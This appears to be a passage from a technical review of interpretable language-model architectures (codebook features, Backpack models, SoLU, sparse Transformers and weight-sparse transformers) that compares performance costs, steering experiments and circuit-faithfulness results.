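The first test used a finite state machine, a process that moves between 100 numbered states. Each state has ten possible successors, all equally likely, and the model sees each state as two separate digits. A random guess at the next state would be valid 10 percent of the time. The team trained small four-layer transformers on these sequences and checked how often the transitions they generated were valid:

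| Codebooks on | Codes selected (k) | Next-token accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 46.4% | 96.8% |
| attention | 1 | 46.3% | 96.4% |
| attention and feed-forward | 1 | 45.3% | 63.7% |
| attention and feed-forward | 4 | 46.0% | 76.3% |
| attention and feed-forward | 16 | 46.3% | 91.5% |
| attention and feed-forward | 128 | 46.4% | 95.8% |

In the third row, next-token accuracy falls by only about one point, but the share of valid transitions falls by a third. A model can lose a lot of ability while its prediction quality changes little, as with the TopK models on ARC-Easy.

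Tamkin and colleagues interpreted the third-row model. In its later feed-forward blocks, they found codes that responded to a particular state, such as one active on the 0 of state 40. These codes identified their states with 97.1 percent precision on average, compared with 70.5 percent for the best single neuron at the same recall (the share of a state's appearances it catches). Each block has only 128 neurons, but the codes also distinguished many of the 686 valid combinations of a state and the digit after it. The list let the model separate features that would otherwise have had to share neurons.

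Some codes covered several states, especially in later layers, where states sharing a code tended to have similar successors. This merging makes sense for prediction, but it means a code doesn't always identify a single state.

When the team replaced the state codes in the feed-forward blocks with those of another state, the predictions shifted almost entirely to that state's successors. Changing a single block had much less effect, because several layers stored the same information. This is strong evidence that the codes affect the output, but it comes from a model that produces invalid transitions more than a third of the time. The versions that perform nearly as well as the original have either no codebooks on their feed-forward blocks or many more active codes to interpret.

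### The cost in language models

The larger experiment fine-tuned Pythia, an open language model, on Wikipedia articles, with codebooks on either its attention heads or its feed-forward blocks:

| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 410 million parameters | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| Ordinary, 160 million parameters | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| Attention codebooks, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| Attention codebooks, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
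| Feed-forward codebooks, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| Feed-forward codebooks, 16 groups with k = 64 | 2.57 | 48.5% |

With k = 8, the 410-million-parameter model does no better than an ordinary model less than half its size, though Tamkin and colleagues describe the degradation as modest. The model in the last row recovers most of the lost performance by splitting each block's output into 16 pieces, each with its own codebook. Each block then has 1,024 active codes, as many as its output has dimensions, so the codes are no longer a short description of the output.

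Even with k = 8, the model's 384 attention heads activate 3,072 codes for every token, which is a lot to read. With the default 10,000 codes per head, they add about 246 million parameters to the model. Generation was 51 to 69 percent slower, depending on how the software searched for similar codes.

Performance fell less in a one-layer model trained on children's stories, which had a loss of 1.66 compared with 1.57 without codebooks. Most of its codes were interpretable, whereas many in the larger model were not. Where the team found clear patterns, such as years beginning with 2, the codes were on average over 30 percent more precise than the best matching neurons. But the team picked codes that looked simple before writing the patterns to test them, which they acknowledge may favour the codes. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) criticizes the work for relying mainly on qualitative evidence.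 The team used the 160-million-parameter model only to compare performance, though its matching loss would also have made it a good baseline for readability.

### How many states a list allows

A codebook that selects k codes from a list of C has at most C!/(k!(C − k)!) different outputs. For a list of 1,024 codes, this number rises quickly with k:

| Codes selected from 1,024 | Possible outputs | Information in bits |
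|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 2 | 523,776 | 19.0 |
| 4 | about 46 billion | 35.4 |
| 8 | about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 64.7 |

Choosing 8 of 1,024 codes gives about as many possible outputs as four unrestricted 16-bit numbers. This severely limits a vector with hundreds of dimensions, but there are still too many outputs to list. Training on a trillion tokens would produce at most one in 29 million of them. A reader can study all 1,024 codes separately, but this explains the outputs only if each code means the same thing in every combination. Tamkin and colleagues raise the possibility that codes 1 and 2 together could represent happiness while codes 1 and 3 represent cars. They think selecting codes by similarity makes such schemes difficult, but it doesn't rule them out.

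In the Pythia model, each head chooses 8 codes from 10,000, which allows 91 bits. A layer's 16 heads together allow 1,456 bits, about one eleventh of the 16,384 bits in a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16-bit precision. The team compares the 16,384 bits with the 91 bits of a single head, which overstates the bottleneck.

A code is either selected or not, with no partial strengths, so an unselected code contributes exactly zero and can't carry information at a low level that a reader would overlook. But a single code also can't represent degree, such as how positive a review is. The model has to use different codes for different degrees or spread the information over several codes and tokens.

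### Steering with codes

To steer the language models, the team looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some text, then kept those that seemed to follow a topic. They activated these codes at every token as the model generated text. In the Pythia model, the share of texts mentioning football rose from 7.5 to 47.5 percent when they replaced one code in each affected head, and to 95 percent when they replaced all eight codes. In the children's-story model, the share mentioning dragons rose from 2.5 to 65 percent. The 2024 version of *Codebook Features* also reports steering the gender of pronouns.

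These results cover more topics than the single sampled texts for TopK models, but the measure is crude. A text counted as about video games if it contained the word "game", so a football report could qualify. Replacing all eight codes also removes everything else the head would have contributed. The team notes that the steered children's stories were often incoherent, although they usually introduced the topics grammatically.

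### A prediction that adds up

Five months before codebook features appeared, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, had used learned lists differently. A Backpack gives every token in its vocabulary several sense vectors, usually 16, which don't depend on context. To predict the next token, an ordinary transformer reads the text and sets a weight for each sense of each token so far. The final vector is the weighted sum:

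oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

Here C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense l of the token at position j, and αₗᵢⱼ is its weight in the prediction made at position i. For each i and l, the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1 over all positions j, so they lie on a simplex with one corner for each token in the text.

The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of oᵢ with that token's embedding. Because oᵢ is a weighted sum and the dot product is linear, each sense adds its weight times its own dot product to the score. Suppose one sense of "nurse" has a weight of 0.5 and dot products of 4 with "she" and 1 with "he". It adds 2 to the score for "she" and 0.5 to the score for "he". If the other senses together add 1 and 2, the total scores are 3 and 2.5. Deleting the sense changes them to exactly 1 and 2.

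This holds for scores but not for probabilities, because softmax computes each probability from all the scores. In the example, "she" goes from 1.65 times as likely as "he" to 0.37 times as likely.

Editing a sense vector doesn't change the weights, because the transformer that sets them takes the tokens' embeddings as input rather than their sense vectors. For a given text, we can therefore calculate the effect of an edit in advance, though later weights do change once the edit alters what the model writes. We have no such guarantee when we change a code inside a transformer, because later layers respond to it non-linearly.

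Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Differential Backpack Language Models* by removing senses from trained models. The scores changed by the calculated amounts, up to rounding error. When they added a small non-linear network after the sum, the calculated contributions were typically wrong by 43 to 48 percent.

### The size needed to match an ordinary model

Hewitt and colleagues compared each Backpack with an ordinary transformer of the same size as the one inside it:

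| Ordinary size | Backpack size | Ordinary perplexity | Backpack perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 40 million | 34.4 | 31.5 |
| 70 million | 100 million | 24.5 | 23.5 |
| 124 million | 170 million | 20.2 | 20.1 |

The largest Backpack needs 37 percent more parameters than a transformer to reach the same loss, and takes about 1.4 times as long to run. It predicts the last word of LAMBADA passages slightly better (37.5 percent compared with 34.9), but does worse on BLiMP, a test of grammar (76.3 percent compared with 81.9). At the smaller sizes, the extra parameters gave Backpacks a clear advantage in perplexity, but this almost disappeared at the largest size. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results don't suggest that the overhead shrinks as models grow.

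Skianis and colleagues compared a Backpack with an ordinary transformer, each with about 70 million parameters. The Backpack had a perplexity of 24.60 on Wikipedia text and the transformer had 21.09, a difference of 0.15 nats. The Backpack had 8 layers and the transformer had 14, because the Backpack's senses used the other parameters. Most of the difference in perplexity came from this difference in depth, since an ordinary 8-layer transformer had a perplexity of 23.38.

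### Reading and editing senses

A sense's dot products with the vocabulary show which tokens it makes more likely. For "science", one sense raises the scores of "fiction" and "literacy", another those of "replication" and "citation", and a third that of "religion". These aren't dictionary senses. Hewitt and colleagues caution that a list of top words shows only a small part of what a sense does, because each sense changes the score of every token.

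In the Backpack model, sense 10 of many profession nouns carried gender stereotypes. In simple sentences with one profession each, the model gave the likelier of "he" and "she" 4.34 times the probability of the other on average. Removing sense 10 reduced this ratio to 2.88, and tuning how much to remove for each profession reduced it to 2.16. A comparable edit to an ordinary transformer's embeddings reduced its ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72. But sense 10 also encodes things other than gender. For "developer", it strongly lowers the scores of "corruption" and "HR" as well as those of "she" and "her".

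In another experiment, the team removed the part of each "MacBook" sense that pointed towards "Apple" and added a part pointing towards "HP". The model then wrote about MacBooks as if HP made them. The edit applies wherever the word appears, though the evidence for its effect is only a few samples. The team tested topic control more systematically. Strengthening the relevant senses raised the share of texts on the chosen topic from 7.4 to 35.3 percent. An existing method for steering ordinary transformers reached 37.7 percent, but at that strength its texts resembled human writing much less.

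### The network that sets the weights

Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, but that they "believe no architecture is." The sense vectors for "good" are the same in "The film was good" and "The film was not good". The negation can change how the model uses those vectors only by changing the weights on them, which are computed by a transformer with an unconstrained residual stream. A reader can see which weights changed, but would need the usual interpretability methods to find out why.

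| | Codebook features | Backpack |
|---|---|---|
| Units to study | codes in each codebook | senses of each token |
| Effect of removing one unit | requires a test | exact change in every score |
| Parts left unread | how blocks select and use codes | the transformer that sets the weights |

If the prediction depends mostly on how the weights combine the senses, the senses might mean very little by themselves. Hewitt and colleagues point out that enough independent sense vectors could serve as an arbitrary basis. With 768 dimensions and 16 senses per token, a text of 48 tokens could supply enough. Non-negative weights restrict the combinations but don't force each sense to have a clear meaning. If the senses had no clear meaning, their contributions would still add up exactly, but they wouldn't help a person understand the prediction.

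Predictions do at least depend heavily on a few contributions. A text of 512 tokens has 8,192 contributions, but when Skianis and colleagues removed the ten largest, the correct token's probability fell by a factor of about 40. Removing ten random ones made almost no difference.

### Allowing negative weights

A weighted average of sense vectors can only reach points between them. For two sense vectors u and v, 0.5u + 0.5v is one such point, but 1.5u − 0.5v lies beyond u and requires a negative weight. Skianis and colleagues allowed negative weights by computing each set of weights as one softmax minus a multiple of another. At 70 million parameters, this lowered perplexity from 24.60 to 23.52, closing 31 percent of the gap to the ordinary transformer, and the senses' contributions still add up exactly. Not allowing negative values also seemed to account for much of the performance loss in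 TopK models.

Allowing negative weights isn't enough alone. Another rule that allows them scored 24.72, and removing every restriction on the weights gave 26.67, so some structure evidently helps training. The gain also shrinks as models get larger. At 350 million parameters, the perplexities were 20.48 for the original design, 19.96 for the new one and 18.02 for an ordinary transformer.

The new weights can cancel wrong meanings, but this is only a small part of what they do. In a financial sentence, the weight on the river sense of "bank" falls from −0.10 to −0.50, which counts against words about rivers. But when the team removed the negative weights from a trained model, the damage was slightly greater after words with a single dictionary meaning than after words with many.

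### Later work

*Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) later applied the Backpack design to Chinese characters. Skianis and colleagues describe how researchers have also used sense vectors to edit models and reduce bias in search. Codebook research has moved towards explaining models that are already trained. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) learns codes that summarize activations across layers. People could work out the model's predictions from its visualizations 78 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a clustering method. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) also uses a codebook as an alternative to clustering. These methods avoid the loss of accuracy, but the models they explain don't compute with the codes.

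The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) lists the behavior of codebook features in larger models as an open question. It also warns that summing fixed sense vectors may not be enough where word meanings interact non-linearly.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, from the company Guide Labs, applies an additive output layer at a larger scale than Backpack models. The layer rebuilds the final vector as a weighted sum of concept vectors. The concepts form one list for the whole model, whereas a Backpack's senses belong to particular tokens. As in a Backpack, an ordinary transformer determines how strongly each concept contributes. Guide Labs reports in its *Steerling-8B* (2026) announcement that the model, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, performs within range of models trained on two to seven times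 as much data.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Guide Labs claims that capability and interpretability improve together as its models grow. Even if they do, the constraint could still make the models perform worse than unconstrained models of the same size and training.

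## Constraining feed-forward neurons and leaving the residual stream free

A feed-forward block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds to the residual stream. The entries between the two matrices are the block's neurons. They are a promising place for a constraint that does little harm to performance, because they already form a privileged basis and limiting them doesn't interfere with the additions in the stream.

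### SoLU

Anthropic tried such a constraint in 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual non-linear function with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. It multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's softmax weight:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · softmax(x)ᵢ

With four neurons, it works like this:

| Input | Softmax weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
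| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

In the first row, the large values almost eliminate the small ones. The other two inputs both have length 4, but the one on a single neuron keeps 95 percent of its length and the one spread over four neurons keeps 25 percent. SoLU therefore discourages, but doesn't prevent, the model from spreading a feature over several neurons.

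With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the gap grew with model size. Adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU recovered the performance. In comparisons of models with up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, each SoLU model with the LayerNorm matched an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, a difference of about 0.01 nats in loss. Training slowed by less than 1 percent. Across seven sets of tasks, these SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, with no consistent trend overall.

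To measure readability, some of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 percent to about 60 percent.

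At 64 layers, the share of neurons that seemed interpretable rose only from 33 to 42 percent. With 60 neurons per model, a gap of 9 points is about one standard error, so chance could explain all of it. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent subtler concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognize, but they didn't test this. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU itself may account for only part of the improvement.

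The team found neurons of a kind they had struggled to find before, especially in early layers. For example, three neurons responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none responded to it in English.

### Features hidden by normalization

The LayerNorm that brought the loss back down also weakened the constraint. It subtracts the mean of the neurons' values and divides by their standard deviation, so it enlarges a vector whose values are all small. Suppose a feature spread over two neurons produces the input (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0). SoLU reduces this to (0.12, 0.12, 0, 0), which a reader might dismiss as noise. LayerNorm then turns it into (1, 1, −1, −1), the same output it would produce if the feature were five times as strong.

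The researchers examined the values before LayerNorm, but the rest of the model uses the values after it. The softmax divides every neuron's value by the same total, and LayerNorm cancels this division. The model would therefore compute the same outputs if each neuron applied x · eˣ by itself, so the competition between neurons affects only the values before LayerNorm.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU had produced two groups of features, some aligned with single neurons and others spread over many neurons at low values. One researcher checked about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, its weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. This was an informal check of one neuron, and the researcher knew which examples were which. The team still considered SoLU an improvement, but warned that it could lead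 people to believe wrongly that they had understood all the features. They later became more pessimistic about their rating method, because a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to others when weakly active.

### Why sparsity may not be enough

Anthropic then tried much stricter sparsity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, since no feature can be a combination of neurons, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

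They explain this with a small example. Every text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines the next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, so training favours it.

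Bricken and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders after concluding that architectural changes can't make a language model fully monosemantic. But in their example, the incentive for a neuron to have several meanings comes from a shortage of neurons. With three neurons, one each for features A, B and C, the model could recognize D when all three were off. The loss would be zero and each neuron would have one meaning. Real text has far more than four features, so it is an open question how many neurons would be enough.

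### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov and colleagues (2026) combined strict sparsity with many more neurons. Their feed-forward block computes

V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where x is the block's input and V_in and V_out are its two matrices. The design has no normalization between TopK and the second matrix, so it avoids the particular loophole in SoLU.

The models have 5 layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The team trained them on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each block has 256 × M neurons, where M is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. K, the number of neurons that can be active, is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. The team trained one model for each of the 35 combinations of M and K, using about 4.9 billion tokens per model. Every 1,000 steps, they reset neurons that almost never fired.

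For their detailed analysis they chose the model with M = 32 and K = 8, in which about 0.1 percent of neurons are active for any token. Its AutoInterp score is well above those of the dense models, which have no limit on active neurons:

| Model | Neurons per block | AutoInterp | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
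| Sparse, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The gap is too large to attribute to the choice of 100 neurons from each model. But all the models used the same random seed, so the intervals can't include variation between training runs.

The researchers also inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons from the sparse model by hand and found a recognizable concept for each. One responds to planning verbs, another to the moral at the end of a story, and a third to loud noises. This is a better result than the one-active-neuron experiments suggested, and the large number of neurons probably helps.

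The AutoInterp scores provide less evidence about weak activations, because the test chose active examples in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron. One published example, a neuron in the fourth layer, fires most strongly on the colon or dash in phrases such as "she saw something strange –". At half its maximum activation, it often fires on "a", and at about a tenth, on words such as "that", "it" and "in". These weaker activations might have something in common, but they don't fit the description of the neuron as a punctuation detector.

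### Small circuits

The team also searched for circuits behind 16 predictions, including the "eat" example. For 15 of them, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep 95 percent of the next word's probability. The median circuit had 12 neurons, the smallest 3 and the largest 49.

Some circuits leave out far more of what produces the prediction than the "eat" circuit, whose deletion left 20 percent of the probability. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but deleting them left 90 percent of the probability. In another story, twelve neurons were enough to predict "treasure", and deleting them left 61 percent. With 20 neurons per circuit, deleting the circuit left a median of 12 percent.

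The circuits are small partly because of the design. With 8 active neurons in each of 5 blocks, at most 40 are active for any one token. The circuits also keep all the attention heads intact, and the model already assigned a probability of at least 80 percent to every word tested. Korznikov and colleagues report no circuits for the dense models, so we can't tell how much the constraint reduced the number of neurons needed.

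### The price in width

The team summarized the losses of their models with a formula:

L = 1.696 · M⁻⁰·⁰³⁸ · K⁻⁰·⁰¹⁵

Reducing K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8⁰·⁰¹⁵, or about 1.03. To cancel this increase, M has to grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3. The extremes of the confidence intervals for both exponents put this factor between about 1.9 and 3.0.

This is only a rough estimate. The formula predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, but the measured loss is 1.466. That error is about half the effect of reducing K from 64 to 8.

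The factor of 2.3 also understates the total overhead, because a model with K = 64 is already very sparse. At a width of 8,192, fewer than 1 percent of its neurons can be active. A comparison with a dense model, which has no limit on active neurons, is more informative. The sparse model needs eight times the width to reach the same loss, and it has about 22 million weights, excluding embeddings, compared with about 4 million for the dense model.

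We can also estimate how much the constraint raises the loss at a fixed width. If width helps dense models as much as the formula implies, making the dense model eight times wider would lower its loss by about 8 percent, to roughly 1.35. The sparse model's loss would then be about 0.11 nats higher than that of a dense model with the same number of neurons.

Sparse activations save some computation, but less than one might expect from the number of active neurons. The model has to calculate all 8,192 values before it can choose the largest 8, so it can skip multiplications only in the second matrix. Even if software skipped all of those, the model's feed-forward blocks would need about four times as many multiplications as the loss-matched model's.

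*Spark Transformer* (2025) uses sparsity to make models faster, with a predictor that needs little compute to estimate which neurons will matter. With 8 percent of neurons active, adding the predictor also gave better quality than TopK alone. A similar predictor might help a model designed for readability, though at K = 8 it would have to identify a much smaller fraction of the neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues are optimistic about larger models because mixture-of-experts designs already make feed-forward layers 8 to 64 times wider without a proportional increase in computation. Those designs save computation by choosing a few groups of neurons before calculating the values inside them. TopK over the whole layer doesn't save computation this way.

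Adding width also becomes less effective when many neurons die. At M = 64 and K = 8, 22.9 percent of neurons were dead, so doubling the width from 8,192 to 16,384 increased working neurons by only 60 percent, from about 7,900 to 12,600. At K = 16, 15.7 percent of the widest model's neurons were dead.

### Children's stories and an unread stream

TinyStories has a small vocabulary and simple plots, so 8,192 neurons per block may be nearly enough to cover the features that matter. General web text needs many more, and a model short of neurons could again benefit from polysemantic ones. The team acknowledges that the neurons mostly represent surface patterns, characters' states and simple story conventions, and that models this small can't represent abstract reasoning. SoLU's benefit shrank in the largest SoLU model, which is another reason to be cautious about extrapolating from five layers.

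The residual stream also remains dense. The five blocks have 40,960 neurons, and all of them write to the same 256 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap. The constraint makes it easier to describe when a neuron fires, but the neuron's input is still a dot product with a vector that mixes the outputs of many earlier neurons and attention heads. To explain why the neuron fired, a researcher has to separate those contributions, and the AutoInterp score doesn't measure how difficult that is.

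Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense block with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse blocks with 8,192. They measured which sparse neurons tended to be active along with each dense one. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent of a typical dense neuron's associations. One dense neuron combined words for body parts, verbs after "they", words such as "again" after "together", and expressions of time. This fits the idea that polysemantic neurons result from squeezing many features into too few units. But the dense block learned only to copy the sparse block's outputs, and a block trained to predict text might arrange its features differently.

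### Sparse circuits in ordinary models

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how hard ordinary neurons are to use. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have underestimated them. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses verb forms, such as "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". They kept a small set of feed-forward neurons active, froze the rest at their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

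About 200 neurons reproduced the preference almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were similar in size. The model has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, so the circuit uses at most 0.04 percent of them. The Sparse Transformer's median circuit uses 0.03 percent of its neurons, but the two studies used different tasks, measures and ways of removing neurons.

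Arora and colleagues attribute the result to two changes in method. Earlier comparisons had often used the coordinates of a feed-forward block's output, which are not a privileged basis. Using the neurons before the second matrix instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. The team also estimated each neuron's importance with a better method, called RelP. It calculates gradients while treating attention weights, normalization factors and part of the non-linear function as constants for a given text. It then multiplies each neuron's activation, or the change in activation between two versions of a sentence, by its gradient. This takes one backward pass, while the earlier method used ten.

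They also traced how a chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including ones for Dallas, Texas and naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

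This is good evidence that ordinary neurons can be useful, but a small circuit doesn't show that each of its neurons has a single meaning. A neuron that helps choose "have" could also respond to unrelated things in other texts. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### What constraints could still add

In a follow-up, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared ordinary neurons with transcoders, which are separate sparse networks trained to imitate feed-forward blocks. In Gemma 3 4B, the strongest activations of ordinary neurons were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features. But when the test included weaker activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoders'.

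Ordinary neurons also failed to detect specific concepts. The researchers looked for a unit that detects each of 1,500 common two-word phrases. For 75.6 percent of the phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase in its top example, compared with close to 0 percent for the best neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1 percent. This suggests that extra width helps neurons detect specific concepts even without a constraint designed for readability.

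Transcoders have a weakness too, since their features may not be what the model uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features closely matching single neurons accounted for over half of all feature activations in late layers. Most of the features that reappeared when they trained a transcoder from another seed also closely matched single neurons. When they kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear correction to the block's output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder. Without the correction, the predictions changed a lot.

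The Sparse Transformer needs no such correction because its eight active neurons account exactly for what a block adds to the stream, apart from any fixed bias. The model learned to work with only those neurons, whereas an ordinary model still uses the weak activations that a researcher ignores. This exactness is probably the clearest advantage of a constraint over ordinary neurons.

It also makes the Sparse Transformer useful for testing other methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one of its blocks, each with as many features as the block has neurons. They compared each neuron's output vector with the closest vector the method had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder, so both methods recovered the true vectors only in part. Researchers can't run this check on an ordinary model because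 its true features are unknown. The Sparse Transformer can serve as a test case without matching an ordinary model's efficiency.

The published comparison may overstate the constraint's benefit for models in practical use, because the dense models that scored 0.605 and 0.667 use plain ReLU neurons. Llama and Gemma use gated neurons, which multiply two values, and Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may make neurons sparser. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend keeping only the 64 or so strongest neurons in each block and treating positive and negative activations as separate units. A fairer test would apply both steps to a gated model with the same loss as the Sparse Transformer, then compare AutoInterp scores on both weak and strong activations.

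## Sparse weights instead of constrained activations

Korznikov and colleagues let only a few neurons fire, but each neuron connects to every coordinate of the residual stream. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, by Gao and colleagues, instead allow a quarter of the activations to be nonzero but remove nearly all the connections. Gao and colleagues released the work in November 2025 and presented it at the ICML conference in 2026. Sparse weights are the main alternative to constraining activations. They restrict which coordinates can affect each other without fixing the shape in which the model arranges its vectors.

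### Training with few connections

The models resemble GPT-2 and are trained on Python code written by versions of GPT-4. Most have 8 layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. Each training step ends by setting all but the largest weights to zero. The share kept falls steadily over the first half of training, from all of the weights to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if its next update makes it large enough. The procedure also leaves each neuron at least four connections so that fewer neurons stop activating.

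The model limits activations more mildly. Where blocks read from and write to the stream, and at several points inside the blocks, it keeps the quarter of the entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. The stream itself isn't sparse, because each block reads a sparse copy and the outputs of 16 blocks can together fill all 2,048 coordinates. A coordinate too small for layer 3 to read keeps its value in the stream, so layer 5 may still read it, whereas a TopK language model would have set it to zero.

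### Why few connections single out axes

In an ordinary transformer, we can rotate the residual stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same outputs. With sparse weights, the adjusted matrices would exceed the limit on nonzero weights. Suppose a neuron reads only the second coordinate, with a weight of 3. If we rotate the second and third coordinates by 45 degrees, the neuron needs a weight of about 2.12 on each. A rotation that mixes all 2,048 coordinates would generally give the neuron 2,048 nonzero weights, and the training procedure would delete nearly all of them. In general, only reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs leaves the number of connections unchanged.

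The limit also favors models that put each feature on its own axis. Five neurons use 50 connections to read a feature spread over ten coordinates, but only five connections if the feature has its own coordinate.

This is only an incentive. Gao and colleagues found that concepts are often still spread over several units that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models (those whose weights aren't constrained to be sparse). They also found that the kurtosis of activations rises as weights get sparser, so a few values stand out more. But the outliers that Adam produces show that an axis can stand out without meaning anything, so the circuits are better evidence than kurtosis.

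### Finding a circuit

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues attach an on-off switch to every node, which is a neuron, an attention channel, or a coordinate that a block reads or writes. They train only the switches, minimizing the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. A switch has no useful gradient, so they use a smooth approximation in the backward pass, much as codebook training does. They then adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss. They used this method to measure the 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models of similar loss.

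OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark, using five stream coordinates, two neurons and two attention channels. The neurons turn the opening mark into one signal for "any quotation mark" and another that distinguishes single from double. In layer 10, attention uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit can do the task with the rest of the model removed, and the model fails if the circuit's connections are deleted.

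### Counting brackets

A harder task is to decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether it is nested inside another list. In the circuit for this task, attention in layer 2 averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far and writes the result to stream coordinate 1249. Later layers treat a high value as a sign that the list is nested.

An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0:

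| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |

The long nested list scores lower than the short flat one, so the circuit predicts that the model will close it with a single bracket. The full model made this mistake on long lists, and its errors tracked the value of coordinate 1249. Dense models of similar ability also made the mistake on these lists. Gao and colleagues also used the circuit to write a code comment that made the model close a flat list with two brackets.

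These are strong tests because the circuit predicted errors that nobody had trained it to reproduce. But the explanation covers only six channels of the circuit, with 283 connections, and leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues also removed some redundant steps and rescaled two activations to compensate.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

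A circuit can perform a task without showing how the full model performs it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple stories with three new tasks. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of the tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

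Drori then used the same search to look for a circuit that there was no reason to expect in the model. It had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for correctly predicting "he" or "she". The search can therefore assemble a new behaviour from a model's parts, at least for a behaviour this simple.

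Some circuits also behaved differently from the model on new inputs. In one task, the model reads about two people and has to choose "him" or "her" for the first. Drori searched for circuits using only pairs of opposite gender, where the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender is always right. Many of the circuits chose that pronoun, so they gave the wrong answer whenever both people had the same gender. The full model put 81 percent of the probability on the right answer in those cases.

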